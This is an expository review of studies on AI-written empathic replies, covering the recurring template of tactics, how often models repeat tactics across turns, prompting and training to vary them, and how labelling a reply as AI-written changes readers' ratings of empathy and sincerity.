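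## The shared template in model replies, and prompts that try to vary it

The annotators in these tests judged one reply at a time, so they didn't mark a reply down for resembling hundreds of others. Someone who turns to a chat model every week may start to notice that its replies follow the same order: sympathy, a summary of the problem, then some advice.

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared 3,265 replies by six models with 1,290 by people to test whether model replies follow a recurring order of moves. Most of the model replies fit one such template, which replies can share even when their words differ.

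### Ten tactics

To compare replies with different wording, Gueorguieva and colleagues labelled each phrase by what it does for the person reading it, which they call a tactic. They started with a list from psychology research and revised it as they coded real replies, ending up with ten tactics.

| Tactic | What the phrase does | Example | Letter in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | Gives the supporter's own reaction | "I'm so sorry to hear that" | X |
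| Validation | Treats the person's feelings as reasonable | "You're not overreacting" | V |
| Paraphrasing | Restates the person's situation or feelings | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" | P |
| Empowerment | Praises the person's strength or ability | "You are going to get through this" | E |
| Reappraisal | Offers another way to see the situation | "that was out of your control" | R |
| Advice | Suggests something to do | "Definitely talk to your boss" | A |
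| Information | Gives facts or resources | "Flying is the safest form of travel" | I |
| Questioning | Asks about feelings or events | "How are you feeling?" | None |
| Self-disclosure | Shares the supporter's own experience | "I've had that happen to me before too" | None |
| Assistance | Offers the supporter's own help | "I'm here for you if you want to talk" | None |

Most of a reply's emotional content is in the first three tactics. Each label applies to a phrase, so one sentence can have several labels. In "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed", the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing. Consecutive phrases with the same tactic count once, so a string of suggestions can count as a single piece of advice.

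In the first of the two studies, three human coders labelled an initial batch of 100 replies and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78), so one of them labelled the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the replies in the larger second study. When Gueorguieva and colleagues checked its labels against the human ones, it did well on advice (an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect) but much worse on validation (0.59) and reappraisal (0.45).

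### The template in symbols

Once every phrase has a label, a reply becomes a string of letters, such as XPVPA. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the template as a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more times", a question mark means "once or not at all", and ^ marks the start of the reply. The longest version of the template is:

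`^X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

The table applies it to a GPT-4 Turbo reply. The user had written about flying into rages over a video game, to the point of self-harm.

| Part | Meaning | In the reply |
|---|---|---|
| `^X?` | Perhaps an emotional reaction | "I'm really sorry to hear that" |
| `[PV]+` | Paraphrasing and validation, in any order | The user's rage and frustration, and "It's understandable" |
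| `[XE]?` | Perhaps another reaction, or some praise | "it's concerning that" |
| `[AIP]+` | Advice, information or paraphrasing | "it's leading to such extreme reactions" |
| `[VXER]+` | Validation, a reaction, praise or reappraisal | "It's great that" |
| `[AIP]+` | As above | The user's enjoyment of the game, then tips on time limits, breathing and exercise |
| `[VXER]+` | As above | "losing is part of the learning process" |
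| `[AIP]+` | As above | Tips to talk to someone and to see a therapist |

The template covers 81% of this reply and leaves out some closing reassurance. A shorter reply also counts as a match if it follows the template from the start and ends sooner.

In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family, work, travel and mental health. Twenty-seven freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote the human replies. In the second study, newer models from the same three families answered 1,000 posts, and the human replies were the most upvoted comments of at least 100 words.

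| Writer | Replies that match the template | Share of a matching reply that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| Freelancers | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% |
| **Second study** | | |
| Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 60% | 81% |

Gueorguieva and colleagues built the template from the first study's replies, so the second study is a fairer test of it. Match rates fell for all three model families, by 30 points for Qwen, but stayed far above the commenters' rate.

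The template is loose. After the opening, its two repeating groups together contain seven of the ten tactics, so those seven can follow in any order. A reply with the right opening fails to match only if it asks a question, tells a personal story or offers help before the pattern is complete.

This explains some of the gap between people and models. Self-disclosure appeared in 17% of the freelancers' replies in the first study and 68% of the Reddit comments in the second, but in none of the first study's model replies. A chat model can't truthfully do the same, as GPT-3's "I love U2" showed. It can honestly ask questions, but GPT-4 Turbo did so in only 6% of its replies and Qwen2.5 in 1%.

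The match rate for people also depends heavily on which people are studied. The freelancers matched the template 34 points more often than the Reddit commenters did, a gap nearly as large as the one between the freelancers and the models. The freelancers' psychology training may have taught them the template's order. Some may also have used AI, which Gueorguieva and colleagues discouraged only by discarding obvious cases. And each model produced all 101 of its replies, while the freelancers' replies pool the habits of 27 people, any one of whom might also be predictable. None of this explains why models from three companies follow the same template.

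In the first study, the models and the freelancers both used between five and six different tactics per reply. But the models used nearly the same ones every time, with paraphrasing in at least 97% of each model's replies and validation in at least 90%.

### How readers rated the replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues had 500 people on Prolific rate the first study's replies for empathy from 1 to 5, without telling them who wrote each one. The three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the freelancers' averaged 3.71. The researchers suggest that models do well because they have learned a template that people like.

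That is plausible, but the ratings compare models with freelancers, and their replies differ in more than the order of tactics. A more direct test would use only the human replies, 40% of which fit the template. If readers like the template itself, they should rate those replies higher than the other human replies.

The raters also had little chance to tire of the template, since each read only four to eight replies, including at least one by a person and one by a model. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the pattern to become noticeable only after several interactions. They see a risk even for readers who never notice it, because a model that answers a break-up and a bad day at work in the same way fails to address some of the differences between them.

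### What other prompts change

All the models received the same short prompt, which told them they were "a peer supporter" and asked for "an appropriate and empathic response" of 100 to 150 words. The freelancers were told to write as a close friend would, at any length. Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that they could not study how personas or memory of earlier chats might change a model's tactics, so the template describes what these models do by default.

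In 2023, ChatGPT gave four replies to the man whose dream girl seemed to like someone else. They illustrate on a small scale what a prompt can change. The labels below apply the ten definitions informally and list the tactics present without regard to order.

| Prompt | Tactics in the reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | Paraphrasing (his plan), empowerment (approval of it), advice, emotional expression ("I hope everything works out for you") |
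| Similar examples | Paraphrasing (his plan), advice |
| Two-stage | Emotional expression (an apology), paraphrasing (his sadness, her trip), validation ("It can be tough"), questioning |
| COMET's inferences | Validation ("a tough situation"), paraphrasing (his plan), empowerment (approval of it), emotional expression (hope) |

The two-stage reply opens with an apology and a paraphrase, as the template does. Readers liked replies from two-stage generation best, so part of the technique's appeal may be that it makes replies more like the template. But this reply differs from the template in asking a question and giving no advice.

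*What Users Cannot See* gives better evidence on personas. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 2,991 Reddit posts as a friend, as a therapist and with no persona. Two other models scored the replies on soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's account of who or what was to blame. The figures are changes from the replies with no persona, in standard deviations.

| Persona | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
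|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both personas made the replies more soothing. Replies written as a friend took the user's side more often, while those written as a therapist more often offered another view of events. The shifts were modest, and the mix of behaviours stayed fairly uniform. Each of the three soothing behaviours appeared in at least 80% of all replies, and each of the three reframing behaviours in at least 68%. The scores record which behaviours a reply contains but not their order, so a persona may leave the template intact.

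Laypeople who read a sample of the replies rated them about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave the friend persona 2.87, the therapist persona 2.78 and the model without a persona 2.73. A developer who asked users which persona was more helpful could easily miss that one of them agrees with users more.

*HEART* found that models used a narrower range of strategies than people did. Among the 15 strategies it listed, the gap between the most and least used was 60 percentage points for people and between 71 and 80 for the four model families. The prompt probably contributed to the narrow range, because it included instructions to acknowledge feelings and write only one to three sentences. Human judges still preferred the model's reply in 47% of comparisons and the person's in 36%, with the rest tied.

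*HEART* also rewrote 20 conversations to make the help-seeker angry or resistant. People more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving they had used elsewhere. Leading models outscored the average person on ordinary conversations but only matched the average person on these. Twenty conversations are too few to settle much, and some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model came second in the overall ranking. But the result suggests that relying on a narrow set of strategies is a greater disadvantage when a conversation becomes difficult.

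### Repetition from one turn to the next

In a long conversation, a user may meet the same tactics several times within a few minutes. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, measure this with what they call stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the model's next turn:

stickiness of T = P(T in turn t | T in turn t − 1)

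Suppose a model gives advice in turns 1, 2, 3 and 5 of a six-turn conversation. The turns that follow these are 2, 3, 4 and 6. Two of them (2 and 3) also contain advice, so the stickiness of advice is 2/4, or 0.5.

Zhan and colleagues trained a small model to detect the ten tactics and ran it on 322 real conversations in which people sought emotional support from a chat model. For comparison, they used 50 conversations with human supporters from Kumar and colleagues' data.

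| Supporter | Stickiness | Shared word pairs between turns | BERTScore between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The models repeated tactics about twice as often as people did. BERTScore did not detect this, because two turns can both give advice and still differ in meaning. The tactics the models used most were also the ones they repeated most. Advice appeared in 64% to 89% of their turns, depending on the model.

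Some repetition is bound to happen when turns contain many tactics. The human supporters wrote about 21 words per turn and used only two tactics, so they had little to repeat. Zhan and colleagues partly check for this by also measuring how often a tactic appeared when the previous turn had not contained it. The previous turn made little difference for people but a large one for models, so frequency alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Differences between users might explain it, because the models and the human supporters talked to different people, and someone who keeps asking what to do will keep getting advice.

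These models also date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody has published the same figures for the models people use now. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) tested two somewhat newer small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They split Reddit posts into fragments and sent them one at a time, so that each model's context included its own earlier replies. Llama gave advice in 59% of its turns and validation in 56%, although the model that labeled the replies applied the "validation" label too often.

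The mix did change during a conversation. Star and colleagues used each model's internal states to estimate how much distress it had inferred in the user, and both models explained facts and skills less often as that estimate rose. Models of this size therefore adjust to the user to some extent. However, the fragments were fixed in advance, so users could not object to repeated advice.

Users rated 69 of the conversations that Zhan and colleagues studied, and those whose conversations had higher stickiness were less willing to use the AI again (a correlation of −0.29, p = 0.017). Zhan and colleagues overstate this result when they call it direct evidence that repetition has consequences. They ran eight such tests, and a standard correction for that number would require a p-value below about 0.006. Stickiness had no significant link with how engaged users felt, how successful they thought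 the conversation was or how positive they found it. Causation could also run the other way, with a model repeating itself because the conversation is already going badly.

### Prompts that ask for variety

Zhan and colleagues then tried to reduce stickiness in two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They compared three prompts:

- The plain prompt asked for an empathic reply and didn't mention tactics.
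- The tactic list added definitions of all ten tactics and told the model to vary them from turn to turn.
- The list plus history also told the model which tactics each earlier turn had used, and asked it to favour those it had not used yet.

The researchers also combined each prompt with verbalized sampling, in which the model writes five candidate replies and gives each one a probability. The system drops the least likely candidates and picks one of the rest at random, weighted by those probabilities.

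The models wrote replies at 315 points in the 50 conversations with human supporters. A larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each reply from 1 to 5 on six questions, three about good behaviour, such as validating emotions, and three about bad behaviour, such as giving unsolicited advice. The empathy score combines all six. The table gives the results for the 4B model, and the last two rows are for versions of that model with further training.

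| Method | Words | Tactics per turn | Stickiness | Stickiness if tactics were random | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 21 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 2.90 |
| Plain prompt | 75 | 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 3.75 |
| Tactic list | 74 | 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 3.88 |
| List plus history | 73 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Plain, verbalized sampling | 56 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3.51 |
| List, verbalized sampling | 88 | 4.4 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 3.67 |
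| List plus history, verbalized sampling | 83 | 4.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 3.61 |
| Training for empathy | 205 | 6.6 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 4.62 |
| Training for empathy and novelty | 170 | 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 4.67 |

The "random" column is a rough calculation that isn't in the paper. If the ten tactics were equally likely and chosen at random, each would have a 47% chance of appearing in a turn with 4.7 tactics, regardless of earlier turns. Real tactics aren't equally likely, so the true baseline is probably somewhat higher. Even so, the column shows that much of the difference between the human supporters and the plain prompt comes from how many tactics the model uses per turn.

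The list plus history worked best of the prompts, cutting stickiness from 0.57 to 0.40, below the random level, while hardly changing the number of tactics or the empathy score. The list alone reduced stickiness much less, so the useful part seems to be telling the model what has already happened. On the 1.7B model, the list plus history lowered stickiness from 0.51 to 0.40 and raised empathy from 3.60 to 3.89.

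Verbalized sampling with the plain prompt reached a similar stickiness, but mostly because the replies were shorter and used fewer tactics. Empathy also fell. Zhan and colleagues suspect that models this small can't use the method well.

As a side effect, asking the 4B model for unused tactics raised its score for shifting attention to the supporter from 1.08 to 1.48, the same as the human supporters' score. The list of ten tactics includes self-disclosure, so a model that works through the list will eventually use it. A developer who copies this prompt should probably remove self-disclosure from the list first.

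### Training for variety

The last row of the table is the method that Zhan and colleagues propose, called MINT. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One part of the score is an estimate of empathy from a model trained on counselling dialogues. The other part measures how far the new reply's mix of tactics departs from that of the previous turn:

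D = Σ Q(k) × log(Q(k) / P(k))

Q(k) is the share of tactic k in the new reply, and P(k) is its share in the previous turn. A small amount is added to every count so that no share is zero. If the previous turn was a single sentence of advice, a new reply that is also one sentence of advice scores 0, and one that is a single question scores about 1.2.

Training for empathy alone made the 4B model more repetitive than it was with the plain prompt. Adding the novelty score reduced stickiness from 0.67 to 0.42 without lowering empathy. This is the clearest evidence for the method, since both versions used the same empathy reward. On the 1.7B model, MINT raised empathy to 4.54 but left stickiness at 0.51, the same as with the plain prompt.

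A prompt can therefore reduce repetition about as much as this training does, and on the smaller model the prompt reduced it more. Training has a large advantage in empathy, but replies after training are more than twice as long as the prompted ones, which may account for some of that advantage.

Zhan and colleagues also tried rewarding variety within a single reply. The 4B model then used almost nine of the ten tactics in each reply and talked about itself far more. Its empathy score fell to 3.49, below that of the plain prompt.

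One of the printed conversations gives reason to be careful with all of these scores. A person has been nervously considering therapy, and the human supporter offers to "come sit on the couch with you to watch TV and drink wine". The tagger found no tactic in this reply, although it is an offer of help, and the judge gave it 2.83 for empathy. The 4B model trained with MINT wrote of "small but meaningful steps toward healing" and received the top score of 5. Many people would prefer the human's offer of company, even though the judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

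The conversations were also fixed. Every model continued a dialogue that a human supporter had conducted up to that point, because the help-seeker's next message would not have made sense after a new reply. In the printed examples, stickiness is measured between the model's reply and the human supporter's previous turn, so a low figure means that the model did something different from the person it had replaced. This does not show whether the model would also vary its own replies over a whole conversation. Zhan and colleagues did not test that with live users because it would mean asking people in distress to confide in an experimental system.

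The printed replies suggest that it might not. The 4B model trained with MINT ends its replies to a person burnt out after a promotion, the person considering therapy, and someone who has just lost a job by asking what one small step, or first step, they might take. Stickiness can't detect this habit because it compares each reply only with the turn before it.

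## Whether readers take the replies as genuine

A reader can rate a reply as highly empathic without believing that anyone meant it. Studies of AI empathy often treat four questions as one, though each needs different evidence. Suppose the person whose dog died gets the reply "That makes me so sad for you." Any stranger can judge whether the sentence is empathic, but only the dog's owner can say whether it makes them feel heard. Whether the owner takes it as sincere depends partly on who they think wrote it. Testing one reply can't show whether such replies would still comfort the owner after three months.

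Researchers have plenty of evidence about strangers' ratings and very little about long-term use.

### Ratings by people who don't know the source

People consistently rate AI's written replies as more empathetic than human ones. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent comparisons between the two. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with an average Hedges' g of 0.54 (Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size). If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a g of 0.54 means that a random AI reply would outscore a random human one about 65% of the time.

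In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in medicine. They reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chatbots and health workers answered real patients' questions. AI scored higher in 13 studies, and human dermatologists scored higher in the other two. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. On the same bell-curve assumption, the AI reply would be rated higher about 73% of the time.

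The studies' results vary widely around that average. Chance explains only about 3% of the variation (I² = 97%), so the size of the advantage in any particular setting is hard to predict. The four studies of GPT-3.5 averaged only 0.51. The pooled average also excludes one of the two studies that favoured dermatologists, because it had no usable numbers.

The human replies may also be a weak baseline. In one reviewed study, which took its questions from Reddit, raters considered 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. A doctor answering strangers for free may be trying to give correct information quickly rather than to sound empathic.

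The raters in the 15 studies were clinicians, students or people standing in for patients, and none had asked the question being answered. Fourteen of the studies used unvalidated scales, often a single question about how empathetic the reply was. The review therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how the replies read, but almost none about how the patients would have felt.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton suggests that models' replies get high ratings because they average out individual people's missteps. When many people guess the weight of a cow, their average is usually closer than most of the individual guesses because the errors cancel out. Thornton thinks a language model does something similar with the supportive messages in its training data. If so, the same averaging could explain both why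 people like the replies and why most of them share a template.

### Feeling heard

In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) asked 431 people to imagine receiving an abusive message on social media. The paper's examples of such messages range from mild ("You're an idiot") to severe ("You deserve to die"). Each participant then read three replies to their imagined request for support, one each from GPT-4o, a mental health professional and a layperson. The text introducing each reply didn't identify its writer. The table shows average ratings out of 7.

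| | GPT-4o | Professionals | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.43 | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| Emotional validation | 5.25 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Encouragement to act | 5.22 | 3.61 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in coping | 5.45 | 3.83 | 3.96 |

The results held when Bergner and colleagues controlled for length. They also held among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment. Sotolar and colleagues, by contrast, found that shortening a model's replies removed more than half of its advantage over people, so length may matter more in some settings than others.

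The coping result is harder to interpret than the result for feeling heard, because a long list of suggestions could raise the coping score without making the reader feel understood. Some items on the coping scale cover whether the reply helps the reader make a plan, and the four models in the first part of the research suggested an average of 5.6 coping strategies per reply, compared with 1.3 for people.

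Imagining an insult from a stranger is also very different from receiving one. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) used participants' own problems instead. Each person described a complex situation they were facing and later received a reply from another person or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. Yin and colleagues adjusted the AI's replies to the median length of the human ones, and they still made people feel more heard than the human ones did.

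In a follow-up, outside raters judged that the AI offered more emotional support without making too many practical suggestions. Yin and colleagues think this restraint partly explains its success. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o succeeded in the harassment study while giving a lot of practical advice. Someone facing abuse may want to know what to do next, but a person with a complicated family problem may first want a listener to understand it.

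### The same words with a different label

Raters in blind studies aren't told that a machine is replying, which users of ChatGPT or Claude always know. To isolate the effect of that knowledge, researchers show people the same text but vary what they tell them about its source.

In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI-written, whoever had actually written it. According to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), AI and human replies did about equally well when the labels were accurate, so the AI label cancelled out roughly all of the advantage of the AI's wording.

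*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of label experiments, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply that they believed came from either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote all of the replies. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the test for a class project with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found the same effect.

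Similar penalties appear when people judge advice or messages meant for someone else. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, compared medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues had participants read short accounts of other people's good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In two of their experiments, half of the participants saw accurate labels. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, participants rated relationship advice from people and GPT-4, labelled independently of its true source.

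The table expresses most of the results as Cohen's d.

| Experiment | People | What they judged | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | A reply to their own experience | Empathy fell (d = 0.34) |
| Zhao | 272 | A reply to their own experience | Empathy fell (d = 0.47) |
| Reis and colleagues | 1,050 | Medical advice | Empathy fell (d = 0.27) |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, AI against selected writers | 197 | Replies to other people | AI's lead in compassion fell from 0.65 to 0.27 points out of 5 |
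| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, AI against crisis-line volunteers | 247 | Replies to other people | AI's lead in compassion fell from 0.83 to 0.38 points out of 5 |
| *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, first experiment | 641 | Relationship advice | No significant effect |
| *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, second experiment | 500 | Relationship advice | Quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy (d = 0.21) fell |

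In the two experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, accurate labels cut the AI's lead by more than half, but the AI stayed ahead, even of trained crisis-line volunteers. The human replies were labeled too, so the lead may have shrunk partly because participants rated those replies higher, and not only because they rated the AI's replies lower.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* concludes that evidence for a penalty is limited, but its results give more reason to suspect one. The researchers counted only p-values below 0.01 as significant. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the second experiment would have found a penalty on all four of its measures, and the first would have found one for overall quality. The first experiment's label was also easy to miss, since 288 of the original 931 participants couldn't correctly recall their instructions and were excluded from the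 analysis. In the second experiment, the label and an icon appeared on every page, and the penalty became clearer. The second experiment is closer to the situation of someone who opens ChatGPT to talk about a bereavement.

### Understanding survives the label better than feeling

Rubin and colleagues found that the penalty for labeling a reply as AI-written came mainly from replies that emphasized emotional sharing and care. In Zhao's smaller replication, the AI label significantly lowered ratings of affective empathy and motivational empathy (caring about the person), but its effect on cognitive empathy was not significant (p = 0.078). People seem fairly willing to accept that a machine has understood them, but less willing to accept that it feels or cares.

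According to a Hebrew University summary of the research by Rubin and colleagues, identical messages also seemed more authentic to participants who thought a person had written them. This is direct evidence about perceived sincerity, which empathy ratings measure only indirectly.

Labeling a reply as AI-written lowers its ratings only modestly, and readers who doubt that a chatbot cares can still find its reply very good. In Zhao's study, participants gave the reply an average of more than 8 out of 10 for empathy even when it was labeled as AI.

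### What people choose when they know the source

Participants in label experiments get whatever reply the researchers assign. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants instead chose between a human and an AI responder, and then received a reply that really came from the one they chose. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in written situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. In the fourth, they described six experiences of their own and later received replies to one or two of them.

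| | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, ordinary human replies | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Study 2, ordinary human replies | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Study 3, selected and expert human replies | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Study 4, participants' own experiences | 58.4% | 0.26 |

(The rating is a composite of six items in the first study and of three items about empathy in the others.)

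People chose humans more often but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they received. In the first two studies, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. The AI's lead in ratings shrank to less than a quarter of its former size when the human replies were instead selected for quality or written by crisis-line volunteers.

The ratings cover only the replies that people had asked for. In the fourth study, each participant's two replies also addressed different experiences, one they had wanted a human to respond to and one they had wanted an AI to respond to. If people save their most painful experiences for other people, the human responders had the harder task.

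Wenger and colleagues also asked participants whether each reply felt authentic and whether they felt connected to the responder. Although AI replies had an advantage in rated empathy, they had no reliable lead over good human replies on these two questions, even among people who had chosen AI.

### Wording that makes a chatbot seem less authentic

All these experiments vary the label, the writer or both. A developer usually can't change either, because the product is openly a machine, but can change the claims about the machine in its replies.

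Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, directly tested whether people take a chatbot's empathy as genuine. Participants played a patient and talked to a diagnostic chatbot with one of four scripted styles. In the first, the chatbot claimed to share the patient's feelings, as in "I can really empathize with your fears." In the second, it expressed sympathy, as in "I am sorry to hear that." In the third, it expressed empathy by offering practical help, and in the fourth, it was neutral.

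All three kinds of empathy made the chatbot seem warmer, which was linked to more trust and more willingness to use it. But the two styles that expressed feelings also made it seem less authentic, which worked against that benefit, while the helpful style did not. In a third study, Seitz presented the conversation as one between people, and expressing feelings no longer made the speaker seem less authentic.

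An earlier experiment by Seitz with 403 participants had similar results. Emotional expressions increased the sense of a social presence but lowered authenticity, while caring behaviour did the opposite.

These results matter for current models because their replies commonly begin with "I'm so sorry to hear that." The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found starts with this emotional expression, which closely resembles the sympathetic line in Seitz's experiment. But Seitz's chatbots followed scripts, while a current model can add details of what the person wrote, which may make the whole reply more convincing.

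Seitz compared replies that claim an inner state, including understanding, with replies that do something useful. The "feeling with" category includes statements such as "I understand your anxiety", because written expressions of understanding and shared feeling are hard to separate. The experiments therefore don't compare claiming to feel with showing understanding. Naming a detail of the user's situation without saying "I understand" falls somewhere between Seitz's two categories, and Seitz didn't test it separately.

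Avoiding emotional language altogether could make a chatbot seem less supportive. Seitz's review includes a 2018 experiment by Liu and Sundar, in which a health chatbot's expressions of sympathy and shared feeling made people feel more supported than expressions of understanding did. The same phrase can apparently make a chatbot seem both more supportive and less authentic, and a single question about empathy would not separate these effects.

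The best wording may also depend on the problem. Kim, Kim and Chung (2026), in *Does AI-Driven Empathy Work in Healthcare Marketing?*, found that when an illness carried a stigma, people viewed a chatbot most favourably if it showed no empathy. For other illnesses, cognitive empathy worked better. Perhaps people embarrassed about a condition don't want the conversation to dwell on how they feel about it.

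### What examples, staging and outside knowledge might do

In the experiments on in-context examples, two-stage generation and commonsense inferences, readers judged qualities such as empathy and coherence, not sincerity. Any claim about how these techniques affect perceived sincerity is therefore an inference from studies of labels and wording.

In-context examples carry the most obvious risk, because a model may copy their personal remarks and write something like GPT-3's "I love U2." If a chatbot seems less authentic when it says it is sorry, it would probably seem even less authentic if it claimed to have been at a concert. Examples of listeners who ask good questions shouldn't cause this problem.

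Two-stage generation mostly adds statements about the user, such as naming a man's sadness or recalling that the woman he likes is abroad. These are signs of understanding, and the AI label seems to damage perceived understanding less than other kinds of empathy. However, the technique also led ChatGPT to apologize for the man's sadness, so it doesn't automatically avoid claims of feeling. Confidently naming the wrong emotion could do more damage, because it undermines the one kind of empathy that people readily accept from a machine.

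Commonsense inferences could help if they lead the model to offer practical support, the only empathic style that kept its authenticity in Seitz's experiments. They can also make replies worse, as when ChatGPT told the user with a bug in their hair, "I know how you feel."

A direct test would be simple. Researchers could ask people to describe a real experience, tell them truthfully that an AI would reply, and vary only the prompting technique. Participants would rate separately how sincere and how empathic the reply seemed. Keeping the replies the same length would rule out length as the most obvious alternative explanation for any difference in ratings.

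### Complaints, and what happens with repeated use

Some users object to emotional language from machines in principle. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* describes people's reactions to a chatbot that helped them think differently about stress. One wrote that "The whole mimicking empathy is annoying", and another felt it was "trying too hard". Others found the same chatbot kind, although they knew its messages were automated.

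*Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* collected accounts from people who had chosen to use ChatGPT. A 47-year-old man wrote, "I felt cared for and listened to", and said that it felt good even though he wasn't talking to a human. Comments like these show that both reactions exist, but not how common each is. OpenAI lets users who are irritated by ChatGPT's warmth reduce it in the settings, but the option doesn't show how many people want it.

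A phrase that seems kind at first may become irritating when a reader sees it repeatedly over several days. Most of the experiments above would miss this because participants judged each responder on a single reply. Participants in the first two studies by Wenger and colleagues made 20 choices and read 20 replies, but they did so in one sitting and the replies were about 20 different situations. Ovsyannikova and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people who talked about their emotions for 25 minutes benefited equally whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one conversation per participant.

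People's reactions could improve or worsen with time, and there are reasonable arguments for both. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite evidence that good experiences with AI reduce people's aversion to it. The psychologist Anat Perry, who worked on the label experiments with Rubin, expects reactions to worsen. In *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, an article from British Friends of the Hebrew University, she warns that perceived sincerity may start to disappear as people come to assume that every message is AI-generated. This would affect messages from friends as well as from chatbots.

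The AI penalty showed no sign of fading in Zhao's replication from late 2025. The estimate was larger than the original one, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Users could also tire of a repeated phrase for reasons unrelated to the label, as the link between stickiness and lower willingness to return tentatively suggests. To settle this, researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks and ask about sincerity more than once.

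### Whether empathy needs a feeling behind it

Experiments can show whether people believe a reply is sincere, but not whether that belief should matter. Some judge empathy by how it helps the recipient, while others hold that words lack something essential if they involve no feeling, or no effort or sacrifice, from the speaker.

In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) argue for judging empathic replies by their effect on the recipient, since people comfort one another so that someone in pain will feel understood and cared for. Human empathy is also unreliable because people avoid empathizing with strangers and get tired of it, while ChatGPT did neither in the researchers' tests. On this view, a grieving person has little reason to refuse a reply that helps just because the machine doesn't feel sad.

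In the label experiments, ratings drop when people learn that a chat model wrote the replies, but they stay high, so most of the perceived benefit seems to remain. This partly answers the objection that feeling cared for is not the same as being cared for. The comfort would depend on a deception if it lasted only while people wrongly believed that the reply came from someone who cared.

Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather are the best-known defenders of the view that empathy requires feeling. According to *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, they argued in 2022 that an AI can imitate an understanding of someone's emotions but can't, in principle, have emotional empathy, because it can't experience those emotions. On this view, better wording wouldn't help. Saying "That makes me so sad for you" to someone whose dog has died implies that someone else shares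 a little of their grief. If nobody does, the sentence is false and the owner is still alone with the loss.

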